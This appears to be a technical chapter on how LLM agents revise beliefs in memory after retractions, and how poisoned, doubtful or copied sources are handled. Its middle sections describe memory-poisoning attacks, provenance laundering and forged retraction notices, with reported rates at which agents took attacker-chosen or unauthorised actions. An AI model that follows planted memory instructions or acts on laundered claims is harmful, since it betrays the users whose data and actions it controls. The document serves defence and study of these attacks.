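An agent's memory can withdraw exactly the right records, and the language model can still get the answer wrong. If the magazine retracts its article mid-session, the article's text is still in the model's context window, along with anything the model has already written about the supplier. The model may also have learned the claim in training, which no memory system can undo. Or the retraction may lead the model to reject b3, the belief that the supplier can fill the March order, even though the site audit still supports it.

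Asking the model to rewrite its notes doesn't reliably remove an old claim. In an example from *KEEPER* (2026), an agent's notes recorded that it was in a bathroom and that a metal pot contained an unknown substance. The agent then observed that it was in a kitchen and that the pot was empty. The model corrected the location but kept the claim about the pot through several more updates, despite seeing the empty pot each time. The location in the notes later became wrong again.

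### When a candidate loses priority

Park and colleagues tested how models respond to a retraction. The model first answers a question from a set of facts and rules. The researchers then withdraw one or more of those facts or rules and ask the same question again. The whole conversation stays visible, including the model's first answer.

In the simplest task, the model selects a candidate by priority or, failing that, by highest score. Here is one item in its two versions:

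| Candidate | Scores if the answer should stay | Scores if the answer should change |
|---|---|---|
| U | 701 | 701 |
| X | 774 | 837 |
| S, who has priority | 837 | 774 |

At first, the correct answer is S in both versions. After the researchers withdraw the statement that S has priority, the correct answer is still S in the first version but becomes X in the second.

Park and colleagues show how five models responded to this item. When the models gave only an answer, all five chose X in both versions. When they wrote a brief reason first, two Qwen3 models correctly kept S in the first version. Two Gemma 3 models wrote that X had the highest score, at 774, although S's 837 was still in the conversation. They had dropped S from the comparison, when they should have dropped only S's priority. The researchers picked an item that many models got wrong, so this example doesn't show how common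 the error is.

A model can get the second version right without reconsidering anything, because ruling out S is enough to make X the answer. Only the first version tests whether the model looks for other support.

Across ten open-weight models (models that anyone can download), accuracy on this task was 100% before the retraction. After the retraction, it was 93.1% when the answer should have changed but only 46.7% when it should have stayed the same. When the models wrote out brief reasoning, these figures were 91.8% and 74.5%.

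These models often dropped a conclusion that still had other support. Alternative justifications are meant to prevent this error. A truth maintenance system would keep S because "highest score" is a second justification for it. A purchasing agent that made the same mistake as the models would reject b3 when the magazine retracted its article, and might pay for an unnecessary second audit.

### Errors in both directions

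Park and colleagues adapted three more tasks from existing benchmarks. In bAbI, the model works out where a person is from reports of their movements. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a statement follows from a set of premises. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers:

| Task | Before the retraction | Should stay | Should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
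|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate selection | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| bAbI | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| FOLIO | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| ProofWriter | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

The two logic tasks are harder to interpret because the models got many of the first questions wrong. Also, in some of the "should stay" cases, the withdrawn premise is irrelevant to the conclusion. In a FOLIO example, the model must decide whether Milo the cat is an animal after losing the premise that Anna is a teacher. Only the selection task always requires the model to find a second reason for its answer.

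ProofWriter also showed a model treating "unsupported" as "false". In one item, the researchers withdrew both the fact that a bald eagle was blue and the only rule that could still have established it, so the right answer was "Unknown". Qwen3-32B wrote that the statement could not be derived but answered "False". In TMS terms, when a belief was out, it treated the belief's negation as in.

In *DeltaLogic*, Dhanda (2026) found the opposite error, in which small models kept an answer after its support was removed. Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B got every such case wrong, although each was tested on only 20 to 30 cases across all types. Dhanda showed the models an edited list of premises, whereas Park and colleagues told models which statement to withdraw. In the selection task, the withdrawn statement names S, which may encourage a model to drop S as well.

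One model can make both kinds of error. In Park and colleagues' tests, Qwen3-4B without written reasoning always changed its answer when it should on the selection task, but did so correctly in only 15.4% of the ProofWriter cases. Because its behavior differs this much between tasks, a designer can't simply correct for one general tendency to keep or drop conclusions.

### Instructions help less than training

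Park and colleagues gave five of the models extra instructions after the retraction. The most effective instructions were to judge from the remaining evidence and change the answer only if that evidence required it. They raised accuracy in the "should stay" cases by an average of 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for general advice to answer carefully. On the selection task, the gains were 8.6 and 7.0 points, so explaining how to handle a retraction helped only slightly more than the general advice.

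Fine-tuning, which adjusts a model's weights using extra examples, worked much better. After training on 500 to 1,000 examples of one task, the five models improved on that task's "should stay" cases by an average of 31.5 to 53.2 points. But models trained on candidate selection gained only 2.0 to 6.0 points on the other three tasks and got 3.6 points worse on the FOLIO cases where the answer should change. A company could train a model on the kinds of retraction its agent usually handles, but it would probably need new examples for each kind.

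The model's own earlier answer may not be the main problem. In another experiment, the researchers blocked the last position of the input, from which the model starts its new answer, from drawing directly on the earlier answer. Accuracy in the selection task's "should stay" cases rose by only 0.9 points, while blocking the original evidence instead lowered it by 12.3 points. Information about the earlier answer could still reach the model through other parts of the input, so this doesn't rule out that the answer has an effect.

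### What these results suggest about stronger models

The ten models have between 4 and 32 billion parameters, and their scores vary widely around the average. With written reasoning, three of the 7-billion-parameter models kept the right answer on the selection task only 28% of the time, while the other seven models averaged about 95%. Qwen3-32B got 97.8% even without written reasoning. The strongest systems of late 2026 are far more capable and can reason at much greater length, so this task would probably be easy for them.

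The results show that a model can answer perfectly from fixed facts and still mishandle a retraction. This matters for agents that use small, inexpensive models to maintain their memory. The results don't give an error rate for the strongest systems, or for an agent whose evidence is spread over hundreds of records.

Tests of stronger models have measured related failures. Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026), in *DERELAB*, gave nine models general rules about invented things, added facts one at a time, and asked after each whether a conclusion still held. Nearly all the models handled facts that supported their current answer better than facts that undermined it. Several recognised that a new fact weakened the conclusion but didn't change their answer. GPT-5.1, without extended reasoning, correctly answered 64.3% of the easier questions about rules with exceptions. These tests only added facts,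 so they don't show how the models respond when a supporting fact is withdrawn.

A case in *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) is closer to the overreaction in the selection task. GPT-5.6-Sol, working as a coding agent, had correctly moved six current data files to a different storage tier. It later inherited notes that made a false claim about this work. The model found evidence of which versions were current, then pointed the system to the outdated ones anyway. It did so in two different coding tools. This one case shows that a recent, capable model can abandon correct work even after finding evidence that supports it, but not how often this happens.

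### Claims learned in training

Retracted papers show what happens when a model has learned a claim that its source no longer supports. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) asked three open models, without internet access, about 161 high-profile retracted articles. Given titles and abstracts, the models said that 82% to 88% of the articles had not been retracted. When they did identify a retraction, they often gave the wrong reasons. They made only 28 false reports of retraction among 34,070 sound articles.

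Thelwall tested whether models recognise retractions, but not whether they rely on the retracted findings. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) gives an example in which the small model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct relied on invalidated science, answering confidently without accounting for the later correction. An agent should therefore look up an article's status before relying on it. If the model supplies a claim from its training, the agent should also find and record a source, because a later retraction can't withdraw the claim if memory doesn't link it to that source.

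Another approach is to edit the fact in the model's weights. Such an edit should also change whatever follows from the fact and leave everything else alone. In an example from *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026), changing the team someone belongs to should change other facts that depend on the team, but not the person's nationality. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) writes the result of an edit as

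*F′* = *F* + Δ*F* + *R*(Δ*F*)

where *F* is the original set of facts, Δ*F* is the intended edit, and *R*(Δ*F*) is its unintended effect on other facts. These can include seemingly unrelated facts that the model happens to represent in a similar way.

Early editing methods often failed to update other facts that followed from an edit. The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes RippleEdits, a set of 5,000 edits with 10 to 15 related questions each. Three methods that alter a model's weights averaged less than 50% on these questions, although larger models did better.

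A single weight edit can therefore miss some facts that should be withdrawn and remove others that should stay, and there are no recorded justifications to show which facts it should change. Weight editing also suits corrections better than retractions, because an edit usually replaces one answer with another. An edit also wouldn't change b3 or the plan in the agent's memory, so the agent would still have to follow its stored links.

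### What to show the model after a withdrawal

An agent can leave the old text in the model's input, mark it, or remove it. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Memory Trust Gap*, compared these options for outdated values using four small Qwen3 models. In one scenario, a calendar puts a meeting in Room B while an old note puts it in Room A. The table shows the percentage of correct actions by model size, in billions of parameters:

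| What the model saw | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old and current values, unmarked | 49 | 43 | 37 | 41 |
| Both values, each with its source and date | 79 | 72 | 90 | 95 |
| Current value only | 95 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Removing the old value worked best for every model, though marking it worked nearly as well for the largest. But the marks have to be correct. In a related test, the 8B model chose the wrong action every time when a misleading old note appeared to be newer than the calendar entry. A general instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes made results worse.

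Dates would help even less with a retraction, since the retracted article may be the newest item in memory. Naming the source isn't enough either. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) found that bigger and newer models were no better at giving more weight to reliable sources. If the agent keeps the article in the model's context, it should label the article "retracted" rather than leave the model to infer this from the publisher and date.

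Removing the text may not be enough if the model then patches an answer it has already written. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks for help with a memo for a "review". The assistant assumes this means a board meeting, but the user then explains that the memo is for engineers investigating a failure. The assistant adds technical causes, but the memo still reads like a presentation to the board.

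In tests of two Gemini 2.5 models, traces of the abandoned interpretation were about twice as common in code as in prose, probably because an early assumption can shape a program's whole structure. Having the model keep a summary or a ledger of the current state increased these traces. In a small test, telling it to discard its earlier assumptions and rebuild the answer removed all measured traces, but raised the success rate from 17.5% to only 27.5%. One of the two Gemini models did the grading.

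A more dependable approach is to recompute the answer in a fresh conversation with only the surviving evidence. After the article is retracted, the TMS labels b1 out and b3 in. A program can then give the model b3 and the audit without mentioning the article, so the model has no retraction notice to overreact to. To rewrite a summary, the program can start a new call with only the records that are still in. Park and colleagues always left the original evidence in the conversation, so their results don't show how much a fresh start would help.

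Removal is wrong in two situations. If the agent has already sent the cancellation letter, the model still needs the annotated record of it. If the model learned in training that the supplier was certified, removing the article won't stop it from repeating the claim. In that case, the agent should show the model a short notice that the certificate is unconfirmed, and add that the audit still supports b3 so that the model doesn't drop b3 too.

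The agent can also check the finished answer, but reading it for outdated claims isn't enough, because an answer can depend on an old fact without stating it. Sun and He (2026), in *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not*, give the example of weekend suggestions that still suit Seattle after the user has moved to Austin. On open-ended requests from STALE, GPT-5.5 caught only 38% of the outdated assumptions in draft answers.

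Sun and He therefore start from the facts that have changed and ask whether the draft fits each new value. Their full system, which also checks the dates and quotations behind each change, answered 73.6% of STALE's questions correctly, compared with 68.6% for an earlier version. Their program has to search the user's history to find what has changed. An agent with recorded justifications already has much of this information in the records that went out in the cascade.

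## How should poisoned, doubtful and copied sources be handled?

A retraction notice arrives only after someone finds a problem with a source. Until then, the agent must decide how much to rely on sources that may be hostile, careless or copied from one another. It can restrict what it does with a source's claims and track how much each source adds to its confidence in a conclusion. Both methods require a record of where each belief came from.

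### What poisoned entries do to an agent

Ding and colleagues point out that a poisoned entry can take effect long after the attacker's session ends. Screening the current request doesn't help, because by then the agent already believes the entry.

Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, reproduced four published attacks on eight language models. Without a defence, the agents took the attacker's chosen action in 38.2% of runs, ranging from 7% for the weakest attack to 78% for the strongest. Delay made little difference, since planted entries still worked 51% to 61% of the time with up to eight unrelated sessions in between. With Mem0 as the memory, attacks succeeded in half the episodes.

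Models differed widely. When the planted instructions were undisguised, Gemini 2.5 Flash followed them in 68% of runs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 10%. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may behave differently. In a smaller test, *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) found that GPT-5.3-Codex took a harmful action in 5 of 20 trials, while GPT-5.2 never did.

Screening entries for signs of malice is unreliable. Louck had a language model score entries from 0 to 100 for maliciousness and tried several cut-offs for blocking them. At a cut-off of 75, the agent could do all its legitimate work, but 25.9% of the attacks succeeded. At a cut-off of 5, only 3.7% succeeded, but the filter also blocked two thirds of the legitimate actions. A planted claim can have the same wording as a useful note, and then only its origin distinguishes the two.

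### How a claim loses its origin

Agents often erase this evidence themselves when they write to memory. An agent may save "The user lives in Seattle" whether it got this from the user or from a third party's document, although only the user's own statement should allow it to change their profile. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this *authority collapse* in *When Memory Becomes Authority*. It can happen to true claims and without an attacker, as when an agent saves its own suggestion as the user's decision.

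The researchers built 350 pairs of conversation histories. In each pair, the user stated a claim in one history, while in the other the claim came from a tool, a document or the assistant and the user never adopted it. The researchers tested seven sets of memory-writing instructions, most adapted from products such as Mem0 and Graphiti, with seven language models.

In 48 of the 49 combinations, the agent saved some claims as if they had more authority than their source. In the remaining combination, the agent discarded all 350 unadopted claims. On average, agents kept 26.0% of these claims and saved about two thirds of those without their limits. When seven models then acted on such memories, they took an unauthorised action 50.3% of the time.

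When the writer had to keep each claim, 55.8% of the unadopted claims gained authority. Telling the writer to preserve who made the claim, how certain they were and whether the user had agreed reduced this to 9.9%.

A claim can also lose its origin when a trusted tool repeats text from an untrusted page, or when one agent passes the claim to another. If the purchasing agent tells a colleague that the supplier is certified, the colleague may record the purchasing agent as the source and never learn that the claim came from the trade article. Ouyang and Hou treat messages from agents they can't vouch for as external. Louck's tests don't cover memory that agents share.

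An agent's memory can misrepresent where its content came from even when few attacks succeed. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) had a small model summarise outside content. Only 8.3% of the attacks led to an unauthorised action, but 99.0% of the summaries presented the outside content as the user's own history or as an approved procedure. The agent could still act on these summaries later, during a different task.

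### Passing limits on to derived records

The remedy is to give each source a trust level and pass it on to everything derived from that source. PPMF, the system that Xu and colleagues built, has six levels. From lowest to highest, they are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, confirmed by the user, and system. A derived claim *q* can have no higher level than its least trusted source:

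trust(*q*) ≤ min {trust(*s*) : *s* supports *q*}

The software around the model assigns these levels according to how the information arrived, so a web page remains external even if it contains the label "user-confirmed". PPMF lets the agent use external claims to answer questions, but requires a recorded user confirmation for the same target before purchases and other actions with outside effects. The purchasing agent could mention b1, which is based on a trade article, but could not cancel a contract because of it without that confirmation.

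MemLineage estimates how strongly each older record influenced a new one, on a scale from 0 to 1. The new record takes the lowest trust level of any older record whose influence exceeds a threshold. Before a sensitive action, MemLineage checks where the important details came from. When the agent pays a bill, for example, the recipient and amount must come from the bill or the user. If an untrusted note has changed the recipient, MemLineage can restore the recipient named on the bill.

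TMA-NM, Louck's system, treats anything derived from an untrusted record as untrusted, even if the agent rewords it. If a trusted tool receives untrusted input, its output is untrusted too. The agent can act on such a record only if two independent trusted sources support it or the user approves that particular action. Repetition by untrusted sources doesn't count as support.

Zhan and colleagues tried a simpler method. A model picks the message that best supports each new memory, and a program labels the memory according to who wrote that message.

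| System | Successful attacks, without and with it | Effect on useful work |
|---|---|---|
| PPMF | 93.3% and 0% | All user-confirmed actions went ahead; 81.4% did when a fifth of the origin records were missing |
| MemLineage | 3 of 3 kinds of attack and none | Kept 9 of 13 legitimate actions that mixed trusted and untrusted records |
| TMA-NM | 38.2% and 0% | As much as without it; dropping the two-source rule cut success from 96% to 77% |
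| Labels from Zhan and colleagues | 16.9% and 0% | Success was 39.7% without labels and 40.0% with them |

The zero attack success rates are less impressive than they look, because any system that refuses every sensitive action based on an untrusted record will stop these attacks whenever its labels are right. PPMF's perfect score on useful work covers only actions that the user had already confirmed, so an agent working alone for weeks would still have to stop and ask. TMA-NM also asks the user whenever a legitimate action depends on an uncorroborated, untrusted source.

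A cruder gate, which refused any sensitive action with an untrusted record in view, blocked all 13 of the same cases. If one record in ten is external and, as in the earlier example, the model reads twenty records but needs only three, a conclusion that inherits the lowest trust level among all twenty has a 12% chance of avoiding an untrusted label. That chance rises to 73% if the conclusion inherits only from the three it needs.

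PPMF's minimum rule also ignores alternative support. Under this rule, the article pulls b3, the belief that the supplier can fill the March order, down to "external" even if the site audit alone would establish it at a higher level. Anyone could then lower the agent's trust in a sound belief by publishing a web page that agrees with it. With separate justifications, the agent can take the lowest level within each one and then the highest of the results:

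trust(b3) = max(min(*A*, *B*), *C*)

*A*, *B* and *C* are the levels of the article, the email and the audit. Pollock's program OSCAR computed the strength of arguments in the same way.

### Where inherited trust fails

An inherited trust level, like a cascade, can fail to reach the end of a chain. Ouyang and Hou consider a chain in which the estimated influence starts at 0.9 and falls by 30% with each further rewording, to 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and then 0.22. With a threshold of 0.3, the fifth link no longer counts as strong. MemLineage by default trusts a record that has no strong link to an untrusted one, so five rewordings would turn an external claim into a trusted one.

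Louck compared two defaults for handling records of unclear origin in a defence modelled on MemLineage. Trusting them let through 78% of the attacks that the agent had summarised. Distrusting them stopped all of those attacks but also blocked every legitimate action whose origin was unclear. Under both defaults, 74% of attacks that arrived through a trusted tool succeeded.

An agent that checks only the details of an action can also miss the reason for it, much as MemTX's gate could accept an irrelevant postal address. A cancellation letter's address and contract number would come from the company's own files even if the decision to cancel rested on a web page, so the agent should also check the trust level of b3.

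These gates also do little about false advice. Louck reports that poisoned entries continued to bias answers under every defence, including TMA-NM, which only blocks actions. If the agent falsely tells a manager that the main supplier is certified and the manager cancels the backup contract, the gate has no agent action to block.

TMA-NM's two-source rule counts how many separate trusted sources support a claim, but two of those sources may have taken it from the same article. The agent would have to record the copying, as it did for the copied audit in the assumption-based TMS.

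### When the retraction is false

The backup supplier would profit if the agent wrongly stopped believing b3. Forged notices retracting the article and the audit would be enough to withdraw b3 and the plan, and the company would keep paying the backup's fee. A false retraction of a heavily used source can withdraw hundreds of sound beliefs at once, while a planted claim adds one false belief. A false notice can affect more beliefs when the agent records its dependencies more completely. Ding and colleagues list rollback as a separate attack surface.

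Xu and colleagues measured a related danger in PPMF, which relies on records of what the user has confirmed and how risky each action is. When they forged 10% of the confirmations, 8.8% of the attacks succeeded. When they lowered the risk labels on 10% of the actions, 11.2% succeeded. The tests show that an attacker who can alter the records controlling trust doesn't need to plant a convincing claim. The rates for false retractions could be quite different, because a false retraction removes trust, whereas a forged confirmation raises it.

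A TMS can already store a retraction notice as a belief with its own justification. The agent should also give the notice a trust level and follow rules about who may retract what. The magazine can retract its article, and the auditors can retract their report. Anyone else can give the agent a reason to doubt a source but can't retract it. PPMF ties each exception to a particular user, target and type of action. A notice could similarly name the exact article and version, so that a problem with one story doesn't discredit the whole magazine.

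The agent might only delay irreversible actions when a notice arrives, and start the cascade once it has verified the notice. In the earlier example, the backup supplier charges $5,000 a month, so waiting a day for the magazine to reply would cost about $170, which is worth paying to protect a $100,000 order. The backup supplier could also exploit this rule by sending a new notice every day. The agent should ignore repeated notices that contain nothing new, and trust a sender less once one of its notices proves false.

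Mistaken withdrawals must also be reversible. Tether, from Wang and colleagues, recalculates its withdrawals at every read, so a verdict can count as passing again once the agent removes a false report of failure. When MemLineage deletes an entry, it keeps the original in a log and adds a signed marker with the reason, so nobody can remove a record unnoticed. The signature shows who ordered the deletion, but not whether they were right. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* by Wang and colleagues found that logs that reveal tampering are still rarely reported.

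Strict rules about who may retract a source can also suppress a genuine warning. If only the auditors can retract their report, the agent will ignore an employee who says the auditors invented it. The employee's message should reduce the agent's confidence in the audit without removing the audit, which requires more than the two labels "in" and "out".

### Degrees of support

An agent can use probabilities to represent partial support. Suppose it starts with even odds (1 to 1) that the supplier can fill the March order. It then learns that the supplier passed a site audit. If 80% of capable suppliers pass such an audit and 20% of incapable ones do, passing has a *likelihood ratio* of 80/20 = 4. The agent multiplies its odds by this ratio and gets 4 to 1.

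A reference from a former customer has a likelihood ratio of 3. If it is independent of the audit, it raises the odds to 12 to 1, or 92%. If the auditors then retract their report, the agent removes the audit's factor of 4, which leaves 3 to 1, or 75%. But if the customer copied the audit's findings, the reference added no evidence, and the retraction returns the odds to 1 to 1.

The last column below uses the earlier assumption that missing the March order would cost $100,000. Keeping the backup supplier would cost $15,000.

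| Situation | Odds | Probability | Expected cost of cancelling now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent sources, both stand | 12 to 1 | 92% | $7,700 |
| Independent sources, audit retracted | 3 to 1 | 75% | $25,000 |
| Copied reference, both stand | 4 to 1 | 80% | $20,000 |
| Copied reference, audit retracted | 1 to 1 | 50% | $50,000 |

If the agent has time only to cancel or keep the backup, it should cancel in the first situation and keep the backup in the other three. A justification-based TMS that treated either source as enough would label b3 "in" in the first three situations. Its labels would therefore not show when losing the audit changes the decision, or that cancelling was never a good idea if the reference was copied.

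The same method can handle a doubtful retraction. Suppose the sources are independent and the agent thinks there is an even chance that the auditors' notice is forged. If a genuine notice would remove the audit's support but reveal nothing else about the supplier, the agent's confidence should be halfway between 92% and 75%, or about 84%. That leaves a 16% risk of failure, slightly above the 15% at which cancelling the backup stops being worthwhile, so the agent should keep the backup while it verifies the notice.

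Good likelihood ratios are hard to get. A company might know how often its auditors have been right, but for most web pages the ratio would have to be a rough estimate from a language model. The ratios also need adjusting when sources are partly independent. A customer who had read the audit but also placed orders with the supplier should get a ratio between 1 and 3.

### Why a single score is not enough

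Suppose the agent has saved only "the supplier can fill the March order, 92%". When the auditors retract their report, the agent can't tell from that number how much confidence to remove. An audit with a ratio of 12 and a reference that added nothing would give 92%, and removing the audit would leave 50%. An audit with a ratio of 2 and a reference with a ratio of 6 would also give 92%, but removing the audit would leave 86%.

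Saving the audit's ratio next to the score helps, because the agent can then divide 12 by 4. But the resulting odds of 3 to 1 are wrong if the agent had counted a copied reference as independent. The odds should then fall to 1 to 1. To recalculate its confidence after any retraction, the agent needs the starting odds, the ratio for each source, and a record of which sources drew on which others. A TMS stores the information in that record as justifications.

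*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BeliefMem, which stores several possible conclusions with a score for each. If an online service keeps timing out, a typical memory might record that the service has failed, and the agent would never try it again. BeliefMem can also keep the possibility that the service is temporarily limiting requests. In a simulation of household tasks, agents with BeliefMem succeeded 58.7% of the time, compared with 54.0% for the best alternative. When the researchers planted mistakes, agents with BeliefMem corrected them nearly twice as often as agents that stored single conclusions.

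A new conclusion starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. When more evidence supports it, BeliefMem raises its score *p* to

*p*′ = min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

where Δ is a language model's estimate of how strong the new evidence is. This is called a *noisy-OR* rule, and it treats each piece of evidence as independent. If an article gives b1 a score of 0.7 and a copy of that article also has a strength of 0.7, the score rises to 0.91. Another copy raises it to 0.97, although the agent has learned nothing new. Liao and colleagues use these scores for ranking and updating, and state that they are not calibrated probabilities.

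BeliefMem has a harsher rule for contradictions. If new evidence supports a different conclusion about the same thing, BeliefMem cuts the old conclusion's score to 0.25, however many sources support it, and starts the new one at 0.7 or higher. A conclusion based on a single false report could therefore outrank one that ten good sources support, which makes a false report almost as damaging as a false retraction.

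BeliefMem stores much of what a retraction would need. Each conclusion has references to its evidence, and the system archives earlier scores. If a score rose from 0.7 to 0.91, a program can work out that the new evidence had a strength of 0.7 and recalculate the score without it. But BeliefMem's update operations only add a conclusion, merge in new evidence or lower a contradicted score, so none of them removes a source's contribution. The calculation also fails once a score reaches 0.99, because further evidence no longer changes the score. Restoring an archived score would discard everything the agent had learned since, as restoring a snapshot does.

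*Memory as Belief* (2026) applies Bayesian methods to lessons from an agent's past attempts at tasks. The model is given several attempts at the same task, each labelled a success or a failure, and is prompted to write rules that will help with similar tasks. It is also instructed to generalise task-specific names and numbers. Generalising makes a rule more widely useful but removes clues to its origin, so the agent would need a stored link to trace the rule back to a mislabelled attempt.
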